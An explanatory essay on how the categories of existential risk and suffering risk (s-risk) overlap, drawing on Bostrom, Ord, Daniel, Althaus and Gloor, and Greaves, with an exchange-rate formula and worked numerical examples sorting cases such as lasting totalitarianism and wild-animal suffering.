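# S-risks and existential risks: where the two categories overlap, with AI lock-in as the example

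## What do "existential risk" and "s-risk" mean?

An existential risk (x-risk) is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's long-term potential. A suffering risk (s-risk) is a risk of an event that causes suffering in cosmically significant amounts. The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularised the term "existential risk" in the early 2000s. "S-risk" appeared about ten years later, among writers who thought that people discussing existential risk paid too little attention to futures in which civilisation survives but a great many beings are miserable.

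Some possible futures belong to both categories. A cruel regime that gained permanent control of the world, perhaps with the help of advanced AI, could ruin humanity's prospects and cause suffering on an enormous scale. An asteroid impact that killed everyone next year would belong only to the existential risk category, because it would end humanity's future without leading to long-lasting suffering on that scale. The boundary between the categories depends on how one defines the terms and on what one thinks makes a future good or bad.

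### Bostrom's definition of existential risk

Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, called a risk existential if the bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life", or would let it survive but "permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

The annihilation half of the definition covers "Earth-originating intelligent life", which is a wider phrase than "the human species". In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) explained that humans might evolve or re-engineer themselves until they no longer met the biological criteria for *Homo sapiens*. This need not be a catastrophe in any sense, and it might be very desirable, depending on what they became.

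The other half covers futures in which intelligent life continues but permanently loses most of its potential. The loss has to be both large and permanent, so a setback that humanity can recover from does not qualify, however terrible. Bostrom's most cautious estimate of that potential assumes that the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and can sustain a billion people at a time. That makes 10^18 years of human life, or about 10^16 lives of a hundred years each. Including space settlement and minds that run on computers raises his lower bound to 10^52 lives of ordinary length. These figures rest on debatable assumptions, but even the smallest number of lives is more than a million times the present population of the Earth.

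Bostrom derived the definition from a grid that sorts risks by scope (the size of the group at risk) and intensity (how badly the outcome would affect each member). The 2002 version has six cells, and existential risks are in the sixth.

| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | Theft of a car | Fatal car crash |
| Local | Recession in one country | Genocide |
| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | Existential risk |

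An outcome is "terminal" if it kills its victims or permanently takes away most of their chance to live the sort of life they aspire to. A lifetime prison sentence or permanent severe brain injury is terminal for one person, and permanent enslavement is terminal for a whole people.

The grid's columns depend on whether the victims can recover, so some of its classifications sound callous at first. Bostrom put a Nazi-style Reich that lasted a decade among the endurable global risks, next to a conventional world war, because humanity could eventually recover from either. He added that such events would be extremely horrible, and that for persecuted groups they could well be terminal. By the same reasoning, a Reich that nobody could ever overthrow would move one cell to the right, from endurable to terminal, even if it were no crueler in any given year.

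In these definitions, whether something is a risk depends on what people know at the time. Before the first test of an atomic bomb, some people worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have. Bostrom still counts the test as the first existential risk that humans made, because given what people knew then, there was some probability of disaster.

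In 2013 Bostrom drew a larger grid. Scope now ranged from one person to "pan-generational", which covers all or almost all future generations, and the most severe category became "crushing", meaning death or a permanent and drastic reduction in quality of life. He defined existential risks as those of at least pan-generational scope and at least crushing severity. In a note, he said both axes could be extended. A disaster of "cosmic scope" would destroy the potential of the whole reachable universe to produce intelligent or self-aware beings, and an outcome of "hellish severity" would be much worse for its victims than death. He did not explore either possibility, but writers on s-risks later did.

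### Where the definition needs a value judgement

The 2013 paper also divides existential risks into four classes. In human extinction, humanity dies out before it reaches technological maturity, roughly the greatest control over nature that it could ever feasibly attain. In permanent stagnation, it survives but never reaches maturity. In a flawed realisation, it reaches maturity in a way that is "dismally and irremediably flawed". In subsequent ruination, it reaches maturity with good prospects but later loses them permanently. Someone with no moral opinions could recognise extinction or stagnation, but recognising a flawed realisation requires some idea of what a good one would be, so Bostrom calls the concept of existential risk partly evaluative.

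He seems to have changed his mind about what counts as an existential catastrophe. In 2002 he wrote that if it really were better not to exist, humanity's choosing to die out should not count as an existential disaster. In his 2013 definition, every premature extinction counts, even one that some theories of value would treat as relatively benign, and an existential catastrophe no longer has to be bad all things considered. The later usage is more convenient because it lets someone say, without contradiction, that an existential catastrophe would be preferable to some other outcome.

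"Potential" is also vague, and some philosophers have tried to replace it with something more exact. Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, proposed a definition based on expected value, the average value of all the ways the future might go, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose the future has a 50% chance of being worth 100 and is otherwise worth nothing, so its expected value is 50. An event then cuts the chance of the good outcome to 1%. The good future is still possible, so in a strict sense the potential remains, but the expected value has fallen to 1. Under the expected-value definition, this is immediately a catastrophe. The philosopher Hilary Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, suggests, though without a conclusive argument, that the two approaches are equivalent on the best understanding of "potential".

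### Extinction, collapse and dystopia

In *The precipice*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2020) defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which he describes as "getting locked into a bad set of futures". He sorts these catastrophes by what gets locked in: a world without humans (extinction), a world where humans survive without civilisation (unrecoverable collapse), or a world where civilisation survives but is stuck for good in a form so bad that it is worth hardly anything (unrecoverable dystopia).

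In an interview with Andy Fitch, Ord gave examples of the two cases in which people survive. A catastrophe might damage civilisation and the environment so badly that the survivors and their descendants could never rebuild and would remain foragers. Or a totalitarian regime might take global power and hold everyone in what he calls "a world in chains".

Ord divides dystopias further by how many of the people living in them want them. The online EA Forum, where followers of the effective altruism movement discuss how to do the most good, has an entry that gives an example of each kind:

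- In an enforced dystopia some people want the system and impose it on the rest. Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* is the familiar picture, and North Korea is arguably a stable local case.
- In an undesired dystopia nobody wants the system, but nobody can leave it alone. The blogger Scott Alexander imagined a society with two rules: everyone must give themselves strong electric shocks for eight hours a day, and everyone must unite to kill anyone who breaks either rule. Each citizen hates the arrangement and each obeys, because the others would kill anyone who stopped.
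- In a desired dystopia most of the inhabitants are content with it, or would say so. Bostrom's example is a rich and technically brilliant civilisation that has handed everything over to uploaded minds or AI agents, none of which is conscious. However busy the place looked, there would be nobody there for whom life could go well.

Whether a desired dystopia counts as a catastrophe depends heavily on one's ethics. Someone who thinks that a future without conscious beings harms no one may not consider Bostrom's example a catastrophe. Most of us would gladly accept a future in which everyone permanently enjoyed the standard of living of the most privileged people in today's richest countries. But a classical utilitarian, who wants the greatest possible total of happiness over suffering, might call it a dystopia if it ruled out a vastly better future.

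According to Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity?*, Ord did not mean his reference to "humanity" to exclude the value of other animals, successors to *Homo sapiens*, or creatures elsewhere in the cosmos. A future in which humans prosper at the expense of countless other sentient beings can therefore count as a failure of humanity's potential under his definition.

### The habit of meaning only extinction

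Many people use "existential risk" to mean extinction risk, the risk that humanity dies out. Bostrom remarked in 2013 that most discussion until then had dealt exclusively with extinction. The EA Forum's *Existential catastrophe* entry still warns against confusing the two, and points out that humanity can lose its potential even if the species survives indefinitely.

*Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), by David Althaus and Lukas Gloor, collects examples of people treating "existential risk" as a synonym for extinction risk. The article was written for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group whose main concern is preventing s-risks. In September 2016, Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk described its subject as "human extinction-level risks". The journalist Ross Andersen, writing about Bostrom's work, moved from "human extinction risks" to "existential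 risks" as if the two were the same.

The two authors also objected that the proper definition of existential risk lumps together events that end or stunt civilisation and events that lead to vast suffering, although many value systems would rank the latter as much worse. They wanted a separate word for events that cause vast suffering. They credit the essayist Brian Tomasik with essentially coining it in 2013, and note that Bostrom has used "hyper-existential catastrophe" for the same idea.

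### Two definitions of s-risk

Two definitions of "s-risk" are in use. Max Daniel gave the older one in a 2017 talk, which the Center on Long-Term Risk (then called the Foundational Research Institute) published as *S-risks*. He defined an s-risk as a risk of "severe suffering on a cosmic scale", vastly exceeding all the suffering that has existed on Earth so far.

Daniel built this definition on Bostrom's larger grid by going to the far end of both axes, severity and scale. Extinction affects all future human generations and removes everything valuable, while an s-risk, as he described it, threatens sentient life throughout the universe and adds things that anyone would want to avoid. His example of this severity was chickens in battery cages, whose lives are commonly thought so bad that it would be better not to bring them into existence. To explain the scale, he started from an episode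 of *Black Mirror* in which a man breaks the will of an uploaded human mind by making her live through months of solitary confinement in a few seconds. This would be an s-risk if it happened to a very large population of such minds, but not if it happened to only one. Daniel also presented s-risks as a subclass of existential risks, but qualified that claim in the same talk.

The newer definition now appears at the top of Daniel's talk and in Althaus and Gloor's article, last edited in August 2019. Under it, s-risks are risks of events that bring about suffering "in cosmically significant amounts", where "significant" means significant relative to expected future suffering. That expected suffering includes only "action-relevant" suffering, meaning suffering that people's actions could still affect.

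The two definitions measure suffering against different things. Daniel's uses all the suffering in Earth's history so far, while the newer one uses the suffering that people can expect in the future and could still influence, so its result depends on their beliefs about the future. Suppose the suffering in Earth's history so far is one unit, and an event would cause a thousand units. The event is easily an s-risk on Daniel's definition. On the newer one, it is plainly an s-risk if people can expect two thousand units of suffering that they could still influence, since it equals half that amount. If they can expect ten million, it equals one part in ten thousand and probably is not an s-risk.

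The change is justified because a civilisation spread over many star systems could be so populous that even a very low rate of severe illness or cruelty would add up to far more suffering than the Earth has seen. That background level would count as a suffering catastrophe under Daniel's wording, and might fall in the same class as something a million times worse. The relative wording covers only what would make a serious difference to the total.

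"Expected" has its mathematical sense here, so each possible amount of suffering is weighted by its probability. An event that has a one per cent chance of happening and would cause a thousand units of suffering adds ten units to the expected total. An improbable disaster can therefore involve far more suffering than the expected total, even though that total takes the disaster into account.

The restriction to action-relevant suffering addresses a different problem. Planets too distant for anything done on Earth ever to reach might hold more suffering than our descendants could cause or prevent. If the comparison included that suffering, nothing within human influence would look significant, and the category would be useless for deciding what to do. Althaus and Gloor exclude it, while acknowledging that it may far exceed the suffering we can influence.

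The newer definition has its own drawbacks. Deciding whether an event would be an s-risk now requires a forecast of the rest of the future as well as a description of the event, so two people with different forecasts may classify the same event differently. The definition also gives an odd result when little future suffering is expected. Suppose history so far has contained one unit of suffering, and the expected future total is only a hundredth of a unit. An event that caused half a unit would be fifty times the expected total, and so significant, even though history has already contained twice as much. Perhaps the word "cosmically" rules such cases out, but the definition doesn't specify how large an amount has to be to count as cosmic. The older definition has no numerical threshold either.

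### Incidental, agential and natural s-risks

Writers usually sort s-risks by how the suffering comes about, following a scheme by the researcher Tobias Baumann. DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* sets it out as follows.

In an incidental s-risk, suffering is a side effect of pursuing a large-scale goal, and nobody wants it for its own sake. A future civilisation might, for example, run detailed simulations of evolution for scientific purposes without asking whether the simulated animals could feel pain. Daniel imagined a first generation of sentient machines that could not communicate in language, so their makers caused them to suffer without noticing. The nearest historical parallel is factory farming. Meat producers want cheap meat and do not intend to hurt animals, but DiGiovanni reports that the number of land animals killed for meat each year rose from about 10 billion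 in 1970 to about 70 billion in 2020.

Agential s-risks involve intentional harm. A malevolent or vengeful ruler might gain control of very powerful technology and use it to torment enemies on a larger scale than any past dictator could. The agent need not be sadistic. The man in the *Black Mirror* story only wants his victim to obey and has no interest in her pain as such. Daniel concluded from this that competition and conflict can produce severe suffering even if every party dislikes suffering.

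Natural s-risks come from processes that happen without any agent's intervention. On Earth, such processes include hunger, disease and predation among wild animals. The danger is that a future civilisation could relieve such suffering on a very large scale but would not make it a priority, much as people today mostly do little to help wild animals.

The boundaries between these types of s-risk are not sharp. If settlers took wildlife to other planets without considering the animals' welfare, the suffering would be of the natural kind, but DiGiovanni classifies this case as an incidental s-risk because the settlers' project would have caused it.

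### Suffering-focused ethics and the exchange rate

Nearly everyone agrees that suffering is bad, other things being equal, but people disagree about how much it should count against happiness and other good things. Suffering-focused ethics is the family of moral views that give special or overriding weight to preventing suffering. Many people who work on s-risks hold such a view, but one can worry about s-risks without holding one.

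Althaus and Gloor express the disagreement as a normative exchange rate: how many units of happiness it takes, on a given moral view, to outweigh one unit of suffering. Write *H* for the total happiness in some future, *S* for the total suffering, and *r* for the exchange rate. The value of that future is then

*H* − *rS*

and the future is better than nothing only if *H* divided by *S* is greater than *r*. Take a future with 500 units of happiness and 100 of suffering. At an exchange rate of 1 its value is 500 − 100 = 400, a good future. At a rate of 10 it is 500 − 1,000 = −500, and it would have been better for there to be nothing at all. The people making these two judgements need not differ about any fact.

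There is no agreed way to measure an hour of joy against an hour of agony. Althaus and Gloor concede that such comparisons involve subjective judgement, and say that an estimated ratio of happiness to suffering seems meaningless unless one also states the exchange rate between them. In their own discussion of ratios, they assume that extreme happiness is about as good as extreme suffering is bad, which amounts to a rate of 1.

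Some suffering-focused views do not fit the formula because they have no finite rate. They give certain forms of suffering "lexical" priority, which means that an act that adds to such suffering is always worse than one that does not, however much happiness comes with it. The term refers to dictionary order, in which any word beginning with A comes before every word beginning with B. Some forms of negative utilitarianism are lexical in this sense. A person can give this priority to torture and still think that a good holiday outweighs a sunburn.

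A related view, which philosophers call the Asymmetry, concerns only the creation of new lives. On this view, it is bad to create someone whose life will contain more suffering than happiness, but at best neutral to create someone whose life will be happy. Unlike the views just described, the Asymmetry does not imply that relieving suffering comes before making existing people happier. But almost everyone affected by what happens in the far future has yet to be born, so the Asymmetry also gives strong reason to prevent future lives dominated by suffering.

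## Is every s-risk also an existential risk?

Some writers treat s-risks as a subclass of existential risks, some want to keep the two categories separate, and others hold that they overlap without either containing the other. The third view is right on the usual definitions. The size of the overlap depends on how much happiness it takes to outweigh a given amount of suffering, and on how much of its prospects humanity has to lose before the loss counts as existential.

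### Subclass, separation or overlap

In his 2017 talk, which the Center on Long-Term Risk published, Daniel described s-risks as a subclass of existential risks. He placed them at the far end of both axes of Bostrom's grid, and so considered them the worst existential risks.

The argument has a gap because the grid shows how many beings an outcome affects and how badly each fares, but not how everyone else is doing. Although Daniel described s-risks as threatening all sentient life in the universe, which would leave nobody to flourish, his definition required only a vast total of suffering. In a large enough population, a small minority can suffer that much while everyone else lives well.

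In a passage that the Center revised in June 2019, Daniel wrote that some s-risks may not be existential risks, if reaching humanity's full potential could itself involve suffering on an astronomical scale. His example is a universe with one quarter full of suffering and three quarters full of happiness. Someone could regard that as humanity's full potential only if they thought the happiness, or something else of value, outweighed the suffering. Daniel added that preventing the suffering seems valuable even in that universe under all plausible moral views, though its importance may differ between them.

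*Risks of Astronomical Suffering (S-risks)*, a wiki entry by ignoranceprior, Bensinger and eFish, presents s-risks as an example of existential risk because they threaten to curtail the potential of Earth-originating life permanently and drastically. It notes that most existential risks are frightening because they prevent good experiences, whereas s-risks are frightening because they cause bad ones. It also divides existential risks into four groups, according to whether people die out and whether there is immense suffering. Since all four groups are kinds of existential risk, none of them includes a thriving civilisation with a huge suffering minority.

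Althaus and Gloor took the opposite view in their article for the Center on Long-Term Risk. They proposed distinguishing existential risks, meaning risks of "mere" extinction or failed potential, from suffering risks. This distinction would help people express the view that a universe full of torment is far worse than an empty one.

This is sensible advice about vocabulary, but it does not make the two categories exclusive. A permanent global tyranny under which nearly everyone is miserable is a clear case of failed potential, and it also causes a vast amount of suffering. Excluding it from the existential category would require stipulating that failed potential stops being existential when it involves enough suffering. Althaus and Gloor do not make that stipulation. They write that a future with vast happiness and vast suffering involves an s-risk "but not necessarily a (severe) x-risk",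 which leaves room for s-risks that are also existential.

*Venn diagrams of existential, global, and suffering catastrophes*, an EA Forum essay by MichaelA (2020), says that s-risks and existential risks partly overlap and describes both of the other answers as mistakes. Its first diagram divides existential catastrophes into extinction and "failed continuation", which covers unrecoverable collapse and unrecoverable dystopia. The second adds a circle for global catastrophes, and the third shows suffering, existential and global catastrophes as three partly overlapping circles.

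"Global catastrophe" here has Bostrom and Milan Ćirković's loose meaning of an event that seriously damages human well-being on a global scale. Ten million deaths or ten trillion dollars of damage would be enough, ten thousand deaths or ten billion dollars would not, and the cases in between are vague. The extra circle is useful because people may live through a suffering catastrophe without noticing it, for example if the victims are animals or if human misery continues at a steady rate with no sudden rise in deaths.

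MichaelA warned that the third diagram might be inaccurate on a sufficiently suffering-focused view. On such a view, anything short of the near-complete eradication of suffering might count as an existential catastrophe. The region for suffering catastrophes that are not existential would then be almost empty, and it would be correct to call s-risks a subclass of existential risks.

### How the boundary moves with the exchange rate

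The formula for the value of a future, *H* − *rS* (happiness minus suffering multiplied by the exchange rate), makes this dependence exact.

Althaus and Gloor illustrate an s-risk that is not an existential risk with an event that creates 10^25 unhappy beings in a future that already contains 10^35 happy ones. Count each happy being as one unit of happiness and each unhappy being as one unit of suffering. Without the event, the future is worth 10^35. With it, the future is worth

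10^35 − *r* × 10^25

and the share of the value that the event destroys is *r* divided by 10^10. At an exchange rate of 1, the loss is one part in ten billion, which nobody would call drastic. At a rate of 10^9 it is a tenth of the total, and at 10^10 the suffering cancels all the happiness. Above that rate, an empty universe would be better.

A rate of a billion is extreme. Someone who held it would refuse to create one unhappy being even if that were the only way to create 900 million happy ones. People who give the worst suffering lexical priority would refuse at any number, so for them the event could wipe out the value of the whole future. For nearly everyone else, the example works as intended. The paper concedes in a footnote that the event still reduces potential in a weak sense, because the 10^25 beings could have been happy instead. At a rate of 1, counting that lost happiness doubles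 the loss to two parts in ten billion.

Daniel's universe is much closer to the boundary. If each quarter holds one unit of happiness or suffering, the universe's value is 3 − *r*, where *r* is the exchange rate, and it falls to zero when *r* is 3. How much humanity has lost also depends on what the fourth quarter might have held instead.

| Exchange rate | Value of the universe | Loss if the fourth quarter would have been empty | Loss if it would have been happy |
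|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 33% | 50% |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 50% | 62.5% |
| 2 | 1 | 67% | 75% |
| 2.7 | 0.3 | 90% | 92.5% |
| 3 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | −7 | 333% | 275% |

This universe can therefore count as an existential catastrophe even though its happiness outweighs its suffering. At an exchange rate of 1, it contains two units of value on balance, but if people could have filled the whole universe with happiness, they have lost half of the possible value. Whether that loss is drastic depends on the threshold. Greaves, in a survey of definitions, suggests 90% but says that 50% would also be reasonable. Daniel's example is a clear case of an s-risk that is not existential only if the exchange rate is low and even the best achievable future would have included the suffering in the fourth quarter.

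Even an enormous amount of suffering can fall short of an existential catastrophe, because an existential catastrophe requires a drastic loss. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) describes a world government that would permanently make the future 5% less valuable by reducing cultural and moral diversity and increasing authoritarian control. The loss is permanent but not drastic. Suppose a loss of the same size took the form of suffering in a future with 10^35 happy beings. At an exchange rate of 1, there would be 5 × 10^33 unhappy beings, 500 million times as many as in Althaus and Gloor's example, and the loss would still be far too small to count as an existential catastrophe.

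Bostrom wrote that the concept of existential risk is most useful when likely futures divide fairly sharply into very good and very bad ones, and less useful when they vary continuously. Most of the disagreement about whether s-risks count as existential risks concerns futures that contain a great deal of both happiness and suffering. If every likely future were either a paradise or a hell, nearly all large s-risks would be existential at any ordinary exchange rate between happiness and suffering.

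### Does the 10^25 example survive the newer definition?

Althaus and Gloor first gave their example in 2016, when they defined an s-risk by comparison with all the suffering that has existed on Earth. They kept the example when they adopted the relative definition, which requires the suffering to be significant compared with the expected future suffering that people could still influence. 10^25 unhappy beings may be too few to meet that standard.

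Althaus and Gloor report that some prominent effective altruists put the expected ratio of future happiness to future suffering at a million to one. If we assume for now that a future with 10^35 happy beings is certain, this ratio implies 10^29 units of expected suffering. The event in the example adds one ten-thousandth of that amount, which hardly seems significant. Althaus and Gloor think a million to one is much too optimistic, but a lower ratio makes the event look even smaller. At a thousand to one, the expected suffering is 10^32 units, and the event adds one part in ten million.

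The result changes if such a populous future is unlikely. Suppose it has a one in ten thousand chance of happening, and the other possible futures contain too few beings to affect the total noticeably. Expected happiness is then 10^31 units and, with a million units of happiness for each unit of suffering, expected suffering is 10^25 units. The suffering of the 10^25 beings in the event now equals all expected suffering, so the event is clearly an s-risk. The same event can therefore count as an s-risk or not, depending on how likely people think it is that civilisation will spread to other stars.

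A larger event makes the example work under the newer definition too. Suppose the populous future is again certain, with a million happy beings expected for every unhappy one, and the event creates 10^30 unhappy beings among the 10^35 happy ones. The event then causes ten times as much suffering as people expected in total, so it is an s-risk under the newer definition. At an exchange rate of 1, it reduces the future's value by one part in a hundred thousand, so it is not an existential risk.

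More generally, let *R* be the expected ratio of happiness to suffering, and let *m* be the size of an event as a multiple of expected suffering. As long as *R* is greater than *r*, so that the expected future is good on balance, the share of expected value that the event destroys is

*rm* / (*R* − *r*)

For an event that doubles expected suffering, *m* is 1. If someone expects a million units of happiness for each unit of suffering and weighs the two equally, such an event removes about one millionth of the future's expected value. If they expect a ratio of only 3 and have an exchange rate of 2, it removes twice the expected value. Optimists with a low exchange rate will therefore consider many s-risks non-existential, while people who think the future is barely worth having will consider nearly every s-risk existential.

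In a September 2022 comment on MichaelA's essay, Gloor explained why the definition changed. Under the older wording, a galaxy-wide utopia in which people occasionally had headaches would count as an s-risk, and readers could conclude that the whole utopia should be prevented. He and his colleagues had received a lot of feedback that this was off-putting. He also worried that s-risks would seem unimportant if the term covered things that even strongly suffering-focused people would not prioritize. Under the new definition, he wrote, s-risks are unlikely to be negligible on most views about the long-term future, except perhaps on views with a 1:1 exchange rate between utopia and dystopia. The optimist who loses one millionth of the future's value is an example of that exception.

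### Which definitions of existential catastrophe take in s-risks?

So far the test for an existential catastrophe has been a large loss of value. Greaves examines several ways to make that test precise, along with some alternatives to it, and they differ on which s-risks count as existential risks.

The narrowest option is to define existential catastrophe as the premature extinction of intelligent, sentient life that originated on Earth. An s-risk would then be existential only if that life also died out, so a miserable civilisation that lasted for a billion years would not qualify. Greaves finds this concept useful but too narrow to serve as the definition, because people who study these risks worry at least as much about similarly bad outcomes without extinction.

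#### After the event or before it

One can judge an event by its actual outcome or by what people could reasonably expect when it happened. Greaves illustrates the difference with a global dictatorship that has a 99% chance of lasting until humanity dies out and a 1% chance of falling to a rebellion. The takeover destroys nearly all of the future's expected value, so under a definition based on expectations, it is an existential catastrophe on the day it happens. Under a definition based on outcomes, it is only very probably one, and if the rebels win early enough, it was not one.

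The difference matters a good deal for s-risks. Suppose the dictatorship spreads to many star systems and keeps its subjects in misery for a million years before the rebellion succeeds, and a good future lasting billions of years follows. In hindsight, humanity kept most of its potential, so there was no existential catastrophe, but the million years of misery may well have been a suffering catastrophe. Greaves suggests calling the fall of such a regime an "existential eucatastrophe", an event as good as an existential catastrophe is bad. Such an event can restore the prospects of the people who come afterwards, but it does nothing for those who have already suffered.

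Defining an existential catastrophe by its actual results also has an odd consequence. Suppose that helping someone across a road slightly changes who meets whom, and so who is born, and that a century later one of those people sets up a permanent tyranny. The help then counts as an existential catastrophe, because it brought about the loss of most of the future's value. Greaves calls this "arguably a little strange" but does not think anything bad follows, since nobody could have predicted it. The definition of an s-risk also refers to events that "bring about" suffering, so it raises the same puzzle.

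"Bring about" also needs care in a before-the-event definition. In another of Greaves's cases, technology has made a world dictatorship permanent, but only its inner circle knows, and everyone else reasonably hopes to overthrow it. When people discover the truth, their expectations collapse. If one simply updates the probabilities on the news, the discovery itself looks like an existential catastrophe. Greaves prefers to ask what the discovery would cause, an operation that philosophers call counterfactual imaging. The discovery does not make the regime permanent, so the catastrophe happened on the day of the takeover. By the same reasoning, a report revealing that billions of animals suffer in a hidden facility is not an s-risk, though it would raise everyone's estimate of how much suffering there is.

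#### Expected value or potential

Most of the literature follows Bostrom and Ord in defining existential catastrophe by lost potential. Greaves considers three things that "potential" could mean.

Potential could mean the value of the best future that remains possible. On that reading, the dictatorship with a 1% chance of rebellion destroys no potential, since the free future is still possible. Almost no s-risk would count as existential, because there is nearly always some remote chance that the suffering would stop and everything would turn out for the best. Greaves rejects the reading for this reason.

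Humanity's potential could also mean the expected value of the future if humanity behaves as well as it can from now on. On this reading, a disaster that people could end but don't is not an existential catastrophe. If future settlers could relieve the suffering of wild animals across a thousand planets but didn't, humanity's potential would be intact because they could have acted. Many of the most likely s-risks involve this kind of neglect. Greaves thinks this reading is unhelpful, since the scenarios that worry people, including permanent dictatorships, are catastrophes largely because nobody expects humanity to follow the best possible course.

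What remains is to equate potential with expected value, and Greaves favours this. On her own definition, an event is an existential catastrophe if it permanently destroys most, or at least a large part, of humanity's expected value. Write *V* for the expected value of the future as things stand, *V*(C) for its expected value if event C happens, and *V*(X) for its expected value if humanity immediately and painlessly goes extinct. Leaving permanence aside, C is an existential catastrophe if

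*V* − *V*(C) > *a* × (*V* − *V*(X))

where *a* is the large fraction, such as 0.5 or 0.9. Let the future be worth 100 in expectation and extinction be worth 0. With *a* at 0.5, an event has to cost more than 50. A suffering catastrophe that leaves a future worth −50 costs 150, so it qualifies easily. One that leaves a future worth 95 does not.

This test breaks down on the moral views that give most weight to suffering. Suppose that, because of a high exchange rate, someone puts the expected value of the future at −100. Extinction is still worth 0, so the right-hand side becomes 0.5 × (−100 − 0) = −50. An event that changes nothing causes a loss of 0, which is greater than −50, so it counts as an existential catastrophe. So does an event that improves the future by 40, which is a loss of −40. Extinction would be an improvement of 100 on this view, or a loss of −100, so it doesn't count.

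A problem arises even when the expected value is still slightly positive. If expected happiness is 1,000 units, expected suffering is 100 and the exchange rate is 9.9, the future is worth only 10 units, and one more unit of suffering destroys 99% of that value. Anyone making this judgement would have to call a 1% increase in expected suffering an existential catastrophe.

Greaves avoids these results by assuming that premature extinction would be enormously bad. She says people who reject this assumption need another benchmark, though they are likely to still want a concept of existential catastrophe and to count a permanent high-tech tyranny as one. She leaves the choice of benchmark open because it probably depends on why they think extinction would not be so bad. If their reason is the harm humans do to animals, she suggests setting the scale by the value of human lives alone. If their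 reason is a high exchange rate, an absolute amount of suffering might work, but the existential category would then be hard to distinguish from the s-risk category.

#### Does the loss have to be permanent?

Bostrom and Ord both require an existential catastrophe to be permanent, but neither definition of an s-risk requires permanence. Greaves tests the requirement with a deliberately unrealistic story. In the twenty-first century, a powerful sadist creates an astronomical number of people whose whole lives are torture. They outnumber all the people expected to live after 2200. They have no descendants, the sadist dies, and after 2200 life goes on as before.

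With enough victims, this reduces the expected value of the future as much as extinction would, so it is an existential catastrophe if the definition has no permanence condition. It doesn't count if the definition also requires every later generation to have worse prospects, because people living in 2300 would have the same prospects as they would have had anyway. Greaves includes permanence mainly to focus attention on realistic dangers, which would depress welfare throughout the future. The case is still a possible suffering catastrophe that is not an existential one, since it could be the worst event in history and leave humanity's later potential intact. Unlike Daniel's universe, it does not need a low exchange rate.

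### Sorting some cases

The table below sorts seven cases that do not depend on AI. It uses an exchange rate of 1, Greaves's definition with its permanence condition, and the relative definition of an s-risk.

| Case | Category | What could change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| A pandemic kills everyone | Existential only | Humans would otherwise have relieved vast suffering |
| Civilisation collapses for good and the survivors live as foragers | Existential only | As for the pandemic |
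| A cruel totalitarian regime rules the world for as long as humanity lasts | Both | People expect far more suffering in space than one planet could hold |
| Settlers spread wild animals to a great many planets and ignore their suffering | Both | The settlers are happy and numerous enough to outweigh it, or later generations put a stop to it |
| A flourishing civilisation contains a vast suffering minority | S-risk only | A high exchange rate |
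| A sadist tortures an astronomical number of people, and then life returns to normal | S-risk only | A definition without the permanence condition |
| An influenza pandemic kills ten million people, and the world recovers | Neither | A chain of consequences that nobody could predict |

A pandemic that kills everyone is the standard example of an existential risk that is not an s-risk. Several billion painful deaths would be terrible, but they are far too few to be cosmically significant. MichaelA speculates in a footnote that human extinction, or a collapse with no recovery, might count as a suffering catastrophe if there are, or will be, vast numbers of suffering beings elsewhere in the universe whom humans could have helped. This requires a broad reading of "bring about", since humans would not have caused the suffering. It also assumes that humans would have reached those beings and wanted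 to help.

Lasting totalitarianism is the clearest case of overlap. MichaelA describes a regime that keeps many billions of people in each generation in slavery-like conditions, for many generations. Bostrom's most cautious estimate of the future is 10^16 lives over a billion years, about a hundred thousand times the number of people born so far. If most of those lives were miserable, the suffering would be far greater than any in human history. But someone who expects 10^29 units of suffering from a civilisation spread over many galaxies would find 10^16 miserable lives insignificant. On the relative definition, a regime confined to the Earth could therefore be an existential risk without being an s-risk, although it would easily have been an s-risk under the older definition. This is an uncomfortable result for the relative definition, since few people would consider a billion years of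 slavery too small to matter.

The case of animals on other planets is harder to classify, because the people in that future may be doing very well. MichaelA treats it as both an s-risk and an existential risk, describing it as a possible desired dystopia in which humanity never realises that it is doing anything wrong. Asked in a comment why locking in vast nonhuman suffering should count as a failure of humanity's potential, MichaelA replied that a future with astronomical amounts of it is probably nowhere near the best one possible. This doesn't fully answer the question, since a future can fall short of the best without losing most of its value. The overlap is plausible here because of the number of animals. On a planet with a rich ecosystem, wild animals would greatly outnumber the settlers, and if most of them had bad lives, their suffering could cancel the settlers' happiness even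 at an exchange rate of 1. Someone who does not count animal suffering would see neither an s-risk nor an existential risk.

In the flourishing civilisation, the suffering minority is large in absolute terms but small compared with the happy majority. Althaus and Gloor compare the better sort of future to Omelas, the city in Ursula Le Guin's story where everyone's happiness depends on the misery of one child. If the best future humanity could reach similarly depended on suffering, then fulfilling humanity's potential would itself involve a suffering catastrophe. At the end of the story, some citizens walk away from Omelas. Someone who gives suffering enough weight relative to happiness would likewise reject the flourishing civilisation, and move it from "s-risk only" to "both".

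### Hyperexistential risk

A few writers use a narrower term, "hyperexistential risk", for the worst part of the overlap. Yudkowsky's *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, which is about the design of AI systems, describes such a risk as a "fate worse than death". To qualify, the outcome must be worse than everyone dying quickly and the universe then being filled with paperclips. The paperclips stand for matter that has no value either way, so the comparison is with extinction followed by nothing good or bad.

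Under the formula, a future is worse than extinction when *H* − *rS* is less than zero. This is true of Daniel's universe when the exchange rate *r* is above 3, and of Althaus and Gloor's original example when it is above ten billion. The wiki entry by ignoranceprior and colleagues suggests that arguably all s-risks are hyperexistential, because a universe filled with severe suffering would probably be worse than death. That is true of a universe containing only suffering, but many s-risks could also contain a great deal of happiness.

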